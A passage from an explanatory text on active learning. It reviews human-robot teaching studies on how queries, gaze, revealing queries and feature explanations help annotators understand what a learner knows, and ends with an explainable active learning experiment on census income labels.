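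In interviews, people estimated how well Simon would recognise each symbol in future. The man who had followed every request was confident, correctly, that Simon had learned all four symbols perfectly. The other eight people's estimates were unrelated to Simon's actual accuracy. Some called a symbol "50% complete" when Simon had learned it perfectly, and others thought Simon had learned one symbol much better than another when the reverse was true.

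Even the one success is weak evidence that queries reveal what a learner knows. The man said he had stopped keeping track of what might still confuse Simon. When the queries stopped, he was sceptical and asked Simon many test questions, so his confidence may have come largely from the answers. He also gave examples that Simon had not requested, just in case. Simon had learned all four symbols perfectly, so someone who always assumed perfect learning would have given the same estimates.

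Gestures are an unusually difficult way to ask for a label. Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, calls this the *question clarity problem*. A person facing a robot first has to notice that it is asking something, whereas a computer can display the question on a screen. An annotator who sees a complaint and a list of six categories knows she is being asked for a label. But she may assume that the complaint is the next one in the file, and not realise that the model is uncertain about it.

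### Which feature is uncertain?

Suppose she does realise it. In the "red" example, her first label is for a small red circle, and the first query is a small green circle. The two differ only in colour, so she can infer that the learner doesn't yet know whether colour matters. The next query is a large red circle, which differs from the first shape only in size, so she can infer the same about size.

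The last query is a small red square. The learner is unsure only about outline, because her previous answer settled the question of size. But the square differs in both size and outline from the large red circle she has just labelled, so she could easily think that the learner is unsure about both. To see otherwise, she has to compare the square with the small red circle from the beginning. A large red square would have been equally informative for the learner and much clearer to her, but the committee's score does not rank it higher.

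Simon's pairs make this harder. In the pilot, each pair had nine attributes: the colour, outline and size of each piece, and whether the two pieces matched in each respect. Replacing one piece can change six of these.

One remedy is for the learner to ask about the feature directly, which Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, call a *feature query*. They first studied what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking paper circles in layers, and could ask anything before trying the task. They asked about 40 questions each, and 82% were feature queries, such as whether the top circle had to be green. Only 14% were requests to judge an action or an attempt, the nearest equivalent to a label query.

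In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon three kitchen skills, and Simon asked a different type of question about each. Thirteen thought its feature queries were the smartest, though ten found label queries the easiest to answer, and a few needed an experimenter to repeat a feature query before they understood it. Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and did not ask people what they thought Simon had learned. So the experiments show that people find it natural to ask about features and are impressed when a robot does so, but not that feature queries give them a more accurate idea of what the robot has learned.

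### From what is uncertain to what is known

An annotator who reads every query correctly still has to work out what the learner has learned. In the "red" example, the learner is certain about a shape when all the surviving rules give it the same label.

| After label | Shapes the learner is certain about | Shapes still in doubt | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 17 | Small green circle |
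| 2 | 19 | 5 | Large red circle |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | Small red square |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | None |

The second label resolves 12 shapes and the third only one. The annotator sees a single new query after each, so the two labels seem equally informative to her. The large red circle is also only one of the five shapes in doubt at that point. Outline is as uncertain as size, but the program happened to pick a query about size.

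If the learner stopped querying, that would be a clearer sign of what it knows, because it would mean the learner was no longer uncertain about any example in the pool. Many annotation projects stop before that point, with plenty of uncertain examples left.

A learner can also be certain and wrong. After the annotator mistakenly says yes to the small green circle, for example, the leading rules are "small and circle", "small" and "circle". They agree on 12 of the 24 shapes but are wrong about five of those 12. They accept the small green, yellow and blue circles, and reject the large red square and the large red triangle. Because the rules agree on these five shapes, the program has no reason to query them.

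Twelve queries are now tied for best. One of them is the large red circle, which is also among the best queries when she has answered correctly. If the program picks it, she will probably think that the learner has understood "red" and is asking about size, when in fact it has decided that colour is irrelevant. But nine of the 12 shapes are not red. If the program asks about a large blue circle, for instance, she could conclude that something has gone wrong, since a learner that had decided that only red shapes belong would be certain about a blue one. Queries can therefore reveal a false belief, but only to an annotator who asks herself what the learner must believe for the shape to be in doubt.

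In the experiment with 24 teachers, by contrast, Simon asked its questions aloud, so the teachers knew that they were queries. Each teacher taught one concept without queries and then three with them. One remarked that the questions made it "easy to know what he knows and doesn't know". The teachers also estimated how many future objects Simon would identify correctly, and their estimates were more accurate in the sessions with queries.

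Cakmak and colleagues also report that people overestimated Simon's accuracy in the sessions without queries and underestimated it in the sessions with them, where they went on teaching after it had nothing left to learn. Queries could have caused this by drawing people's attention to the learner's doubts and away from what it had already learned. But the pattern could also arise because Simon learned more accurately when it could ask questions. A person who guessed 85% every time would overestimate a poor model and underestimate a perfect one, without having learned anything from the queries. The sessions without queries also always came first, and each teaching method was used with a different concept, so practice and the choice of concept could explain part of the difference.

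Cakmak still suspected in 2012 that people who answer every query can end up with a poor idea of what the robot knows. One of the 24 teachers said that answering a query on every turn was really easy because they "didn't have to think", but answering without thinking is a poor way to keep track of a learner.

### Showing uncertainty by gaze

A learner can also show its uncertainty without asking for a label. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested this with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which players teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. She learns by trial and error from their rewards and keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. Players can also click on an object, such as a bowl, to guide her next action towards it.

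In one version of the game, Sophie looked around before she acted. The program found every action whose estimated value was close to the best, and she looked for one second at the object each action involved. If one action was clearly best, she looked at one object at most before acting. If several were nearly tied, she looked at each of their objects in turn. In the other version, she waited the same length of time before every action and gave no sign of which actions she was considering.

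More than 75 people played the game online, and 53 of them took part in the test of the gaze. Thomaz counted Sophie's uncertainty as low when she had three or fewer actions to choose from, and as high when she had three or more. Players gave 79% of their guidance at low uncertainty with the gaze, compared with 85% without it. At high uncertainty, they gave 48% with the gaze and 36% without it.

Those figures add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three choices count in both categories. The overlap can be removed by subtraction:

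| Actions to choose from | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 52% | 64% |
| Three | 27% | 21% |
| Four or five | 21% | 15% |

So players who saw the gaze shifted some of their guidance to moments when Sophie had more options, though the effect is modest. Both differences meet the usual threshold for significance on a one-tailed test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction, but the difference at high uncertainty narrowly misses it on a two-tailed test (p = 0.054).

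It is also unclear whether the players understood the gaze, because Thomaz measured when they gave guidance and not what they believed Sophie knew. Looking at four objects takes four seconds, so players had more time to click when Sophie was uncertain. They could have given more guidance at those moments even if they didn't see the gaze as a sign of uncertainty. A version in which she paused for just as long without looking at anything would separate the two explanations.

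Still, the gaze conveys more than a query does. It shows all the leading options instead of a single example, and it also indicates Sophie's confidence, since a short look means a clear preference.

Thomaz's other experiment used a physical robot, Leonardo, and a much larger set of signals. People taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of the people, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and made a puzzled gesture when it missed something. For the other half, it looked straight ahead except when it was about to press or point at a button. Thomaz analysed 18 sessions, nine of each kind. People who saw the signals took 105 seconds on average to finish and the others took 176, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

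People who saw the signals were faster mainly in sessions with at least two errors, at 112 seconds against 293 for those who didn't see them. This comparison is less reliable because the signals may have affected how many errors occurred. In sessions with one error or none, people who saw the signals were slightly slower, at 90 seconds against 82.

The videos suggest that the signals helped because people could see from Leonardo's gaze which button their label was about to attach to, before a mistake could cause trouble. Someone who wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo staring at the red one could name the red one instead. People who saw no signals had to check by asking Leonardo to point to buttons, which they did 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people who saw the signals. A query for a label doesn't give annotators this information, because it comes before their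 answer and doesn't show how the learner interpreted it.

### Knowing how the program chooses

Whether a query tells the annotator anything depends on what she believes about its selection. Take the pool of 10,000 examples from earlier, in which the model is uncertain about 1,000. An annotator who thinks that the program draws examples at random should give each query a 10% chance of being one of the 1,000, which is what she would have said before seeing it. If she knows that the program uses uncertainty sampling, she can be sure that it is. If she gives the two possibilities even odds, the chance is

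0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

All three annotators see the same complaint on the same screen.

The misunderstandings in the pilot are less surprising given that Chao and colleagues did not explain the gestures to their seven teachers. Five of the teachers invented their own explanations. Before the later experiment, the experimenter told teachers that Simon could request specific examples. In a 2012 Georgia Tech announcement, Cakmak said that people are not very good at teaching robots because they don't understand how robots learn, and compared the difficulty to that of training a dog.

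Telling annotators how the program picks its queries would take only one sentence in the instructions, so it is probably worth doing. They could then treat a query as evidence of uncertainty, but they would still have to work out which feature was uncertain and what the learner had already learned. A later experiment found that people learned no more about the learner from informative queries than from random ones. With 24 paper shapes, an annotator who knew the learner's method could work all of this out, but she could then also calculate directly from her labels which rules were still possible, and wouldn't need to infer anything from the choice of queries.

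## Choosing queries that also inform the annotator

In the "red" example, the committee gave a confusing query the same score as a clearer one. A program could instead choose some queries for what they show the annotator.

An *informative query* is one whose answer should teach the learner as much as possible. A *revealing query* is one that shows the annotator what the learner does and does not know. In 2021, Soheil Habibian, Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech worked out how a robot can look for queries that are both. The earlier example of the robot that puts away dishes comes from their paper, *Here's What I've Learned*. The robot shows a person two ways of doing a task, and she says which she prefers or that she doesn't know. The robot then updates its estimate of her preferences and chooses the next pair.

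### The robot's belief and the person's belief

The robot assumes that the person scores every movement by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

R(ξ, θ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a movement of the arm, f₁ and f₂ are features measured from it, and the weights θ represent what the person wants. For the dishes, one feature is stacking distance (how far from the stack the plate ends up) and the other is the height at which the robot carries the plate. Someone who wants the plates stacked and kept close to the table has a negative weight for both. The robot can measure the features but must infer the weights from the person's answers, so it keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights.

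That distribution is too complicated to show anyone, so Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey reduce it to a short summary, z*. The program draws many sets of weights from the distribution, finds the best movement for each set, and records the features of those movements. Their means, μ, describe what the robot would do if it started work now. Their standard deviations, σ, describe the robot's uncertainty about each feature. With two features, z* consists of two means and two standard deviations.

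The person can't see z* either, but she can form her own belief about it from the queries. The model assumes that she expects the robot to show movements resembling what it has learned. If μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and standard deviations of the features shown in query Q, then the likelihood of that query from a robot in state z is

P(Q|z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The expression between the bars is the distance between what the query shows and the state z. A feature that differs between the two movements suggests that the robot is still uncertain about it, and a feature that is the same in both suggests that it isn't.

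She combines these likelihoods by Bayes' rule, but remembers only the last k queries:

b(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁|z) × … × P(Q_k|z)

P(z) is her prior belief about the robot's state. Her answers don't appear in the formula because she is assumed to think the robot's state stays fixed over those k queries. This assumption is slightly odd, since the robot is learning from her, but it keeps the calculation simple. The most revealing query is the one that maximizes b(z*), her belief in the robot's true state.

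### Stacking the dishes

Suppose the robot has learned to stack the plates but not how high to carry them. On scales from 0 to 1, its mean is 0 and its spread 0 for stacking distance, and its mean is 0.5 and its spread 0.3 for height. The person considers only one other possibility, that the robot is unsure of both, with both means and both spreads at 0.5. She starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely.

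The robot first shows a low movement that stacks the plate, with features (0, 0), and a high one that misses the stack, with features (1, 1). The means and spreads of this query are all 0.5, which is exactly what she would expect from a robot that is unsure of both. The squared distance from the true state is

0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.54

The true state therefore has a likelihood of e^(−0.54), or 0.58, compared with 1 for the rival. The query misleads her, lowering her belief in the true state from 50% to 0.58/1.58, or 37%.

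If the robot instead shows (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8), both movements stack the plate and only the height differs. The query now matches the true state exactly and is 0.54 from the rival, so her belief rises to 63%. Three such queries in a row raise it to about 83%. (These figures ignore the normalising constants, which make the likelihoods for each state add up to one.)

The limited memory also causes a delay. Say the robot really was unsure of both features for its first three queries, and showed the first pair each time. It then learns to stack and switches to the second pair. With k = 3, the old queries drop out of her memory one at a time:

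| Last three queries | Her belief that the robot has learned to stack |
|---|---|
| Three of the old pair | 17% |
| Two old, one new | 37% |
| One old, two new | 63% |
| Three of the new pair | 83% |

After the first new query, she still thinks it more likely that the robot can't stack.

The percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on the units. If both features ran from 0 to 2 instead, every squared distance would be four times as large, and a single revealing query would raise her belief to 90%, even though she would have seen the same two movements. The likelihood formula has no parameter for how strongly people react to a difference, so the choice of units sets that strength.

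They also depend on which other states she considers. If she adds a third possibility, that the robot is sure of both features and has settled on carrying plates at a height of 0.5, and starts with equal belief in all three, then three revealing queries raise her belief in the true state only to 51%, and she still gives the third possibility 39%. The queries rule out "unsure of both" fairly well, but they barely distinguish a robot that is unsure about height from one that has settled on the middle height.

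### Combining the two aims

A robot that only reveals its state may not learn much from the answers. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey therefore choose the query with the highest value of

I(θ; answer | Q) + λ b(z*)

The first term is the expected information gain about the person's weights. The second is her belief in the robot's true state, multiplied by a constant λ that the designer picks. At λ = 0 the robot chooses queries only for what it will learn, and as λ grows, its choice depends more on what she will understand.

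The aims conflict partly for physical reasons. A plate that stays high throughout can't land on the stack, so the robot can show the greatest contrast in height only if one of the movements misses the stack. As a compromise, the robot can carry one plate low, and carry the other high before lowering it onto the stack. The features might then be (0, 0) and (0, 0.7).

The first term can be calculated for a simplified case in which the robot assigns probability 1 to a weight of −0.71 for stacking distance, and equal probability to weights of −0.71 and +0.71 for height. The person picks the better movement with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward.

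| Movements shown | Information gain | Belief in the true state | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.076 bits | 36.8% | 0.444 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0.7) | 0.043 bits | 62.7% | 0.670 |
| (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | 0.032 bits | 63.2% | 0.664 |

At λ = 1, the robot picks the compromise, which gains a third more information than the most revealing query and gives up only half a percentage point of her belief. The robot makes the same choice for any λ between about 0.13 and 2.4. It picks the misleading query at lower values and the most revealing query at higher ones.

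*Here's What I've Learned* recommends starting with λ = 1 and a memory of at least three queries. The same λ gives transparency less weight when the person considers more possible states, because the second term shrinks. With the third possibility included, for example, one revealing query would bring her belief in the true state only to 40%.

The paper's example of a purely revealing query doesn't quite fit its formula. In the example, both movements rise and fall but have the same average height, so the robot learns nothing from the person's choice between them. But if the height feature is an average, this query has zero spread, which under the formula suggests that the robot is sure about height. To reveal its uncertainty, the robot has to show two different average heights, and then the person's answer is of some use. The conflict between the two aims may therefore be milder than the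 example suggests, at least while the robot is still very unsure.

### Do queries become purely revealing?

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey also offer a proof that, over time, the robot comes to choose queries only to reveal what it has learned. The proof assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and that she always chooses the movement she prefers. They argue that each answer leaves less to find out, so the information gain term shrinks to zero and only the revealing term is left.

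Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this. Suppose a learner has to find a number between 0 and 1 and can ask whether it lies above any chosen point. If the answers are always right, the learner can halve the remaining interval every time, and each answer gives exactly one bit, however many came before. The conclusion holds if the robot chooses from a finite list of queries, because their answers can provide only a limited amount of information. It also holds if the robot allows for some noise in the answers and its belief still narrows, because the two movements then differ less and less clearly in expected reward. Programs in practice usually meet one of these conditions, so the problem is mostly with the argument rather than the method.

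The assumptions about the person matter more. If she changes her mind, the robot may become less certain of her preferences, which makes informative queries worthwhile again, so it goes back to asking them. One participant in the later studies changed preferences several times. Inconsistent answers are also normal in labelling work, as the Upwork workers' disagreements show.

Even if the proof holds, it covers only the queries, and the person may still misread them. It also implies that once the first term is close to zero, the robot keeps asking for answers it has no use for, when showing the person a movement would work just as well. The objective has no stopping criterion, so the person has to decide when she has seen enough.

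### Can people read revealing queries?

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk to test whether people interpret queries as the model assumes. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that moved across a table and had three preferences to learn: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. In three of the six sections, the robot was unsure only about height. In the other three, it was unsure about both height and distance from the ball. Each section showed three queries, all chosen to be as revealing as possible. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference.

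On average, they correctly rated the robot as less sure of height than of the ball or the bowl in the first case, and as less sure of height and the ball than of the bowl in the second (p < .001 for both).

This is good evidence that people can learn something from queries, but the test was fairly easy. The robot was unsure about height and sure about the bowl in every section, so only the ball distinguished the two cases. Participants also saw only revealing queries, so the survey can't show that these work better than informative or random ones. They only had to watch, whereas an annotator also has to decide on an answer.

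A follow-up with another 50 people compared queries that each conveyed the robot's state for every preference with queries that each conveyed it for only one. The robot was unsure about height and the ball. Participants' ratings of the two versions didn't differ significantly (p = .66). The robot had only three preferences to learn, and the researchers expect that conveying all of them in each query may break down as the number grows.

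### Simulated people

The comparison with informative and random queries comes from simulations. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey created 100 simulated people with random preferences, who answered 20 queries in each of two settings. One setting used the robot arm from the survey, and the other used a self-driving car that had to learn about speed, distance from obstacles and lane position.

They measured *human error*, the gap between the robot's state and what the simulated person believes about it. They also measured *regret*, the reward the person would lose if the robot acted on what it had learned instead of on her true preferences.

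| Queries | Does the person learn about the robot? | Does the robot learn about the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Poorly | Slowly |
| Informative | No better than random | Quickly |
| Revealing | Well | No faster than random |
| Combined, λ = 1 | Well | Quickly |

The earlier statement that informative queries tell people no more than random ones rests on this result, so it applies to simulated people.

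A robot that maximises b(z*) was almost certain to do well in the second column, because the simulated people form their beliefs with the same formula that the robot uses to pick its queries. It is more surprising that, as the third column shows, the robot can make its queries so much clearer and still learn as quickly. Probably many pairs of movements are almost equally informative, and the second term makes the robot pick the clearest of them.

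The combined queries weren't easy to answer, though. Simulated people said "I don't know" only slightly less often with them than with the informative queries, and with both kinds they said it more often as the session went on. That increase makes sense, because a robot has to ask about smaller and smaller differences as it learns someone's preferences.

Changing λ shifted the balance between the two aims, as intended. Low values brought the robot's regret close to that of a robot using only informative queries, and high values brought the simulated person's error close to the level for purely revealing ones. Even at λ = 0.5, the lowest nonzero value tested, the robot communicated better than one that considered only information. The length of the person's memory made little difference unless she remembered only the latest query, in which case her error never improved. If she remembered three,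 it fell almost as far as if she remembered all 20. The dishes example shows why remembering one query isn't enough. With k = 1, her belief in the true state stays at 63% however often the robot repeats its revealing query, whereas with k = 10 it would reach 99.5%.

A program could also check what people believe instead of assuming it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a system that teaches people how an AI agent behaves by showing them demonstrations. The system tests people, updates its estimate of what they believe, and uses that estimate to choose the next demonstration. In a user study, this reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. The participants were only learning about the agent, not teaching it, but an annotation tool could do something similar by occasionally asking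 the annotator to predict the model's answer.

### Two studies with real people

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey then compared informative and combined queries in person, using a robot arm with seven joints. Ten people taught it to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task once with each kind of query, without knowing which was which. After eight queries, the robot performed the movement it had learned.

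People found the combined queries easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the uncertain parts of the task (p < .01 for each). Their ratings of the final movements didn't differ significantly (p = .233), and the researchers conclude that the robot learned just as well with combined queries. But a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference, and ratings of the final movement are an indirect measure of learning. The p-values may also be too small, because the analysis seems to treat several ratings from one person as independent. The reported tests have 78 degrees of freedom, while a within-person comparison of ten people would have nine.

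A more objective measure compared the movements in each query with the movement the robot finally learned. With combined queries, they became more similar over the session. With informative queries, the robot often continued to show movements very different from what it had learned, so an annotator could think it had learned poorly even when it had learned well.

The second study tested whether people understood what the robot had learned. Ten new people taught it to sort cups according to three preferences: which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to put the cup at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After 12 queries, people rated how well the robot had learned each preference.

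With informative queries, participants' ratings were near the middle of the scale for all three preferences. With combined queries, they correctly recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The difference was significant for each preference (p < .001). This is the strongest result in the paper because it compares people's beliefs with what the robot was known to have learned and failed to learn. If revealing queries had only made people more confident, the ratings for the cup would have risen too.

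The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes. They could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone, up to a limit of 12 queries. By the researchers' measure, it was usually ready after two to four queries. With informative queries, everyone answered all 12 without choosing to deploy it. With combined queries, people typically deployed it after about six.

People who received informative queries answered eight to ten more than the robot needed, compared with roughly two to four more for people who received combined queries. Informative queries save labels only if someone knows when to stop, and these people didn't. The study didn't test whether people would refuse to deploy a robot that wasn't ready. The sorting task suggests that they would have noticed a missing preference, but in that task they didn't have to decide whether to deploy the robot.

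Revealing queries might also help with errors that the robot makes confidently, although none of the studies tested this. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned that plates should travel high above the table. An informative query could vary something else and show movements at any height. A revealing query has to match the robot's mean estimates, so both movements would be high, and the person would see the mistake. She couldn't correct it by choosing between them, because both answers would be wrong, so she would need some other way to object.

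### From robot movements to text

In these studies, the person could see everything the robot had to learn. There were only two or three features, all known in advance, and each corresponded to something visible, such as height. Labelling text differs from this in almost every respect.

One limitation is that the reward is linear. If height is a single feature with a single weight, higher is always better or always worse. Someone who wants plates carried exactly 20 centimetres above the table can't express this unless a designer adds a feature for the distance from that height. If the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, its queries can't reveal uncertainty about that feature, and the robot may look confident even though it hasn't learned what the person wants.

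The number of features is a greater problem. The summary z* needs two numbers per feature. With only five levels per number, three features give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible states, and eight features give about 153 billion. Nobody could narrow down that many states from three remembered queries. BERT also has no list of features that an annotator would recognise.

The annotator also learns less about the model from a query for a label than from a query for a preference, however well the query is chosen. The two movements in a preference query are samples of the robot's own behaviour, so the person sees what the robot might do. A complaint about a car loan is only an input, and the annotator can't see how the model would classify it unless the program displays the prediction.

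A program could still borrow the general idea. It could choose two complaints that differ mainly in the lender's name and ask for both labels together, which would suggest to the annotator that the model's uncertainty is about whether the name matters. Among complaints with similar uncertainty scores, it could prefer the one most like a complaint she has recently labelled. Both suggestions are based on the robot work and are untested.

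### Naming the uncertain feature

A robot can also say directly what it is unsure about. Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu of MIT tested this in two studies in 2026. In both, the robot had to carry a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person.

In the first, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people teach by guiding the arm by hand. The program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people consistently keep the mug upright but pass the laptop at very different distances, they probably weren't paying attention to the laptop, and the robot's estimate of how much it matters stays uncertain. The robot then tells them, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

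Twelve people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, performed the movement it had learned so far, or gave no guidance. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the robot improved by 0.021 after naming the feature, but got worse by 0.016 after performing its movement and by 0.018 after giving no guidance.

Much of that advantage came from the program rather than from better teaching. When the robot had named a feature, the program weighted the demonstrations on the assumption that people were concentrating on that feature. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant.

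After watching the robot's movement, people often misidentified the feature it was unsure about, but almost all said that they had emphasised the feature once they heard it named. This shows that people can't reliably diagnose a robot's uncertainty just by watching it work. The result is consistent with the earlier survey, because a single movement can show what a robot would do but not how uncertain it is, whereas a pair of movements can show both. Even so, only five people liked the named feature best, while five preferred the demonstration and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred the demonstration found it easier to correct an existing movement.

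The second study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, applies the idea to queries about pairs of movements. It cites the dish-stacking work as a reason for making the robot's learning transparent. The program first sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its belief about each:

- For features that people taught well, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
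- For features that they neglected, it discards the estimate and starts again with no opinion.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot then picks queries by information gain alone. Because most of its remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, it tends to show movements that differ in those features. This makes informative queries somewhat more revealing without a second term or a λ. In simulations with four relevant features and four distractors, this approach improved the robot's reward by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten, compared with standard active learning.

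The robot can also add a sentence that names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. Participants in the dish-stacking studies had asked which movement to choose when one has the right height and the other stacks correctly. If the robot says it is unsure about height, they know to choose the one with the right height.

The sentence also changes the calculation, because the program now assumes that she ignores everything else. In the misleading dish query, one low movement stacks the plate and one high movement misses. If she judges only the height, the information gain rises from 0.076 to 0.085 bits, and she has already learned from the sentence that stacking isn't in doubt. But if she wants plates carried high and cares even more about stacking them, she may choose the low movement. The robot would then treat her choice as evidence that she wants plates carried low.

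Twelve people tried all four combinations of adjusted or unadjusted belief, with or without the sentence. They answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The adjustment and the sentence each improved what the robot learned (p < .001 for both), and they worked better together than their separate effects would predict. People also found the queries easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand when the robot named the feature.

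The sentence didn't suit everyone, and when people ranked the four versions, the differences weren't significant. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few queries and then declined, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested this with people.

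In both studies with people, the program always named the correct feature, so they don't show what happens when it is wrong about its own uncertainty. The second study shows that naming a feature improves the answers, but not quite that it makes the robot transparent, because it asked people whether they understood the purpose of the queries rather than what they thought the robot had learned.

The order of the queries can also inform people. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot that asks for demonstrations from chosen starting positions, in an order meant to help people understand how it chooses. People who had taught this robot transferred their teaching strategy to a new task better than people who had used an earlier method, with a median score of 0.45 against 0. The middle half of the scores for this robot's teachers ranged from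 0 to 0.95, so the approach evidently worked much better for some people than for others.

### Queries compared with displays

A robot can also inform people without using queries. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, where people infer what a robot has learned from its behaviour, from explicit communication through signals such as a screen, speech or vibration. Revealing queries are implicit, but the survey points out that the more efficiently a robot learns, the fewer queries it needs, which gives people fewer chances to see what it knows.

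The survey includes a study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. They could stop the arm at any time and guide it to the right place. In one condition, they could see only the arm's movements. In another, a screen also showed where the arm planned to reach, with green marks where its confidence was high and red marks where it was low. In a third, a headset displayed the planned positions in the room, and a wristband tightened when the robot's confidence was low.

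People who had only the robot's movements to go on were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg it was reaching for, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. With either display, people made no such mistakes. The robot also learned more accurately with the displays, and most accurately with the headset and wristband.

The displays had an advantage in this test because they marked the place that people had to guess. The robot in the first condition didn't choose its movements to be revealing, so the study doesn't compare displays with revealing queries. But it does suggest that people make fewer mistakes when a program shows its prediction and confidence than when they have to infer them. A screen can show a text classifier's prediction and confidence without named features or a model of the annotator's memory.

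## Explaining the model's predictions during labelling

If the screen shows "student loan, 80%" next to a complaint, the annotator can see the model's predicted label and its confidence. An explanation also shows her whether the prediction depends on the word "tuition" or on the name of a lender.

A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one prediction, such as the words that made the model more likely to label a complaint "student loan". A *global explanation* summarises how the model behaves across many examples, often as a short list of rules. Explanations in active learning are usually local, because the annotator is already looking at one example and only has to read the reasons next to it.

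### How a program computes a local explanation

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that adds up evidence from each feature. Let p be the probability that a person earns more than $80,000 a year. Then

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the value of a feature, such as age, and each w is the coefficient that the model has learned for it. The intercept, b, is the total when every feature is zero. A feature's contribution to a prediction is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Here is an invented example of a 38-year-old executive:

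| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive job | 1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Years of education beyond 12 | 4 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Years of age over 30 | 8 | 0.05 | +0.4 |
| Weekly hours over 40 | 10 | 0.03 | +0.3 |
| Never married | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Intercept | | | −2.6 |
| Total | | | −0.9 |

A total of −0.9 gives p = 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 0.29, so the model predicts an income below $80,000. A program can draw the contributions as a bar chart, with one colour for features that raise the estimate and another for features that lower it. Here four of the five features raise the estimate, but the prediction is still "below" because the intercept reflects that most people earn less than $80,000.

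The coefficients are the same for everyone, so a list of them is a simple global explanation. The contributions differ from person to person. For example, someone with eight years of education beyond 12 would get +1.6 for education, which would be the longest bar after the intercept.

The length of a bar also depends on which value of the feature the programmer treats as zero. If the program counted all 16 years of education instead of the four beyond 12, education would contribute +3.2 and the intercept would be −5.0. Every prediction would stay the same, but education would look like by far the most important feature.

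Neural networks have no such list of coefficients, so programs approximate one. A common method, LIME, makes many copies of a complaint with random words removed and records the network's prediction for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The words with the largest coefficients become the explanation, which describes the network's behaviour only for complaints similar to that one. Because the words are removed at random, two runs can highlight different words. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the features that came up most often.

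### An experiment with a live learner

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested bar charts of this kind on people who were training a model. Their 36 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, read profiles from US census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000. The researchers had raised this threshold from the original $50,000 to adjust for inflation since 1994. Twelve participants saw only the profile, as in ordinary active learning. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction. The remaining 12 saw the profile, the prediction and a chart showing the five largest contributions and the intercept.

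Everyone started with 20 practice profiles and learned the right answer after each one. They then labelled 20 queries for an early model and 20 for a late one, in random order. The early model had trained on two labelled profiles and was right 50% to 55% of the time. The late model had trained on 200 further queries, which the program had answered correctly. Both were logistic regressions that queried by entropy and retrained after every label.

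| Stage | What people saw | Model's accuracy after 20 labels | People's agreement with the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile only | 67.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Prediction | 64.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early | Prediction and explanation | 64.0% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late | Profile only | 80.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Prediction | 80.8% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late | Prediction and explanation | 80.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

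Explanations didn't produce better models. The early models gained 12 to 14 percentage points in every group, the late models changed by at most 0.2 points, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

The late models were correct on about 80% of test profiles, but people agreed with them on 48% to 60% of the queries. This gap is expected because the queries are an unrepresentative sample, as explained earlier. It would still confuse participants, who saw predictions they disagreed with on at least four queries in ten. The late queries were also harder for people, whose accuracy fell in all three groups.

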